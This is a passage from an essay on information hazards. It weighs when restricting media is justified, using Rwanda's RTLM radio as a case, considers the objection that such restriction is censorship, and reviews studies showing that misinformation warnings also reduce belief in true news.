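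The Rwandan radio station RTLM is a hard case for the view that media should never be restricted. It broadcast the names and locations of people to kill, and it had a large effect on the violence. American officials considered jamming it in May 1994, but the Pentagon rejected the idea in a memo as ineffective and expensive. Jamming would have been easy to justify because the harm was immediate and the broadcasts were close to orders. The same reasoning would justify removing a recipe for a nerve agent or a call to attack a particular mosque from a platform, but not restricting a feed whose average effect on hostility is too small for most experiments to detect.

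Measures short of a ban need less evidence because they take less away from people and can be reversed if they do no good. For example, a government could require platforms to give researchers data, or to let users choose how to rank their feeds.

### The charge of censorship

Calling an idea hazardous can be a way to silence people. Jessica Taylor notes that cult leaders often keep information from their followers and tell them they aren't ready for it. The followers then lack the facts they need to judge whether the leaders are right, including whether the secrecy is good for them. A government that withholds evidence about a dangerous idea puts its citizens in the same position.

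The objection gets stronger as the harm gets vaguer. Outsiders can eventually check whether an attack breaks an encryption method, but it is hard to check a claim that some opinion will weaken a nation's character. People have made that claim about religious doubt and homosexuality. Müller would restrict dangerous know-how but opposes censoring "corrupting" material unless it is certain to do harm.

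Formal rules against the abuse of secrecy have limited effect, because the officials who would break them are often the only people able to see that they have been broken. Kantrowitz quotes a 1982 order by President Reagan that forbade officials to classify information to hide crimes, inefficiency or embarrassment. He read it as a summary of what people use secrecy for.

Refusing to talk about information hazards would also cause problems, though. Biologists would still have to decide whether to publish a virus genome, but without shared standards or advice from people who had faced the same choice. Governments kept secrets long before Bostrom wrote his paper, and a definition helps critics challenge that secrecy. When an official calls a report hazardous, they can ask what harm it would do, to whom, and how likely others are to discover the information anyway.

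Calling information risky also doesn't commit anyone to suppressing it. Most of the responses on Bostrom's list leave the information available, and censors create one of the dangers he describes, the norm hazard.

### The cost of raising the alarm

Warning people about bad information is an alternative to restricting it, but warnings can also make people doubt good information. Emily Van Duyn and Jessica Collier (2019) had some people read tweets by politicians, journalists and activists about fake news, while others read tweets about the federal budget. Those who read about fake news trusted the media less and were worse at recognizing real news.

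Emma Hoes and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Fact-checks, tips on spotting false news and media coverage of misinformation all made people less likely to believe false claims, but also less likely to believe true ones.

The harm from doubting true stories can outweigh the benefit of rejecting false ones because most people see far more true news than false, as Alberto Acerbi, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier pointed out in 2022. Suppose someone reads 1,000 stories, 50 of them false. A warning reduces the share of false stories she believes from 30% to 20%, and the share of true ones from 80% to 78%. She now believes 5 fewer false stories and 19 fewer true ones. The warning could still be worthwhile if the false stories were about poisonous medicines and the true ones about celebrities, so counting beliefs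 isn't enough to judge it.

The specificity of a warning may also matter. In an experiment by Katherine Clayton and colleagues (2020), a general warning about misleading articles made people less likely to believe true headlines. Labels on particular false headlines, such as "Rated false", did not reduce belief in the true headlines beside them. Hoes and colleagues did find that fact-checks caused some harm, so being specific may not remove the problem entirely. But naming a particular false story would probably do less damage than telling the public that false news is everywhere.
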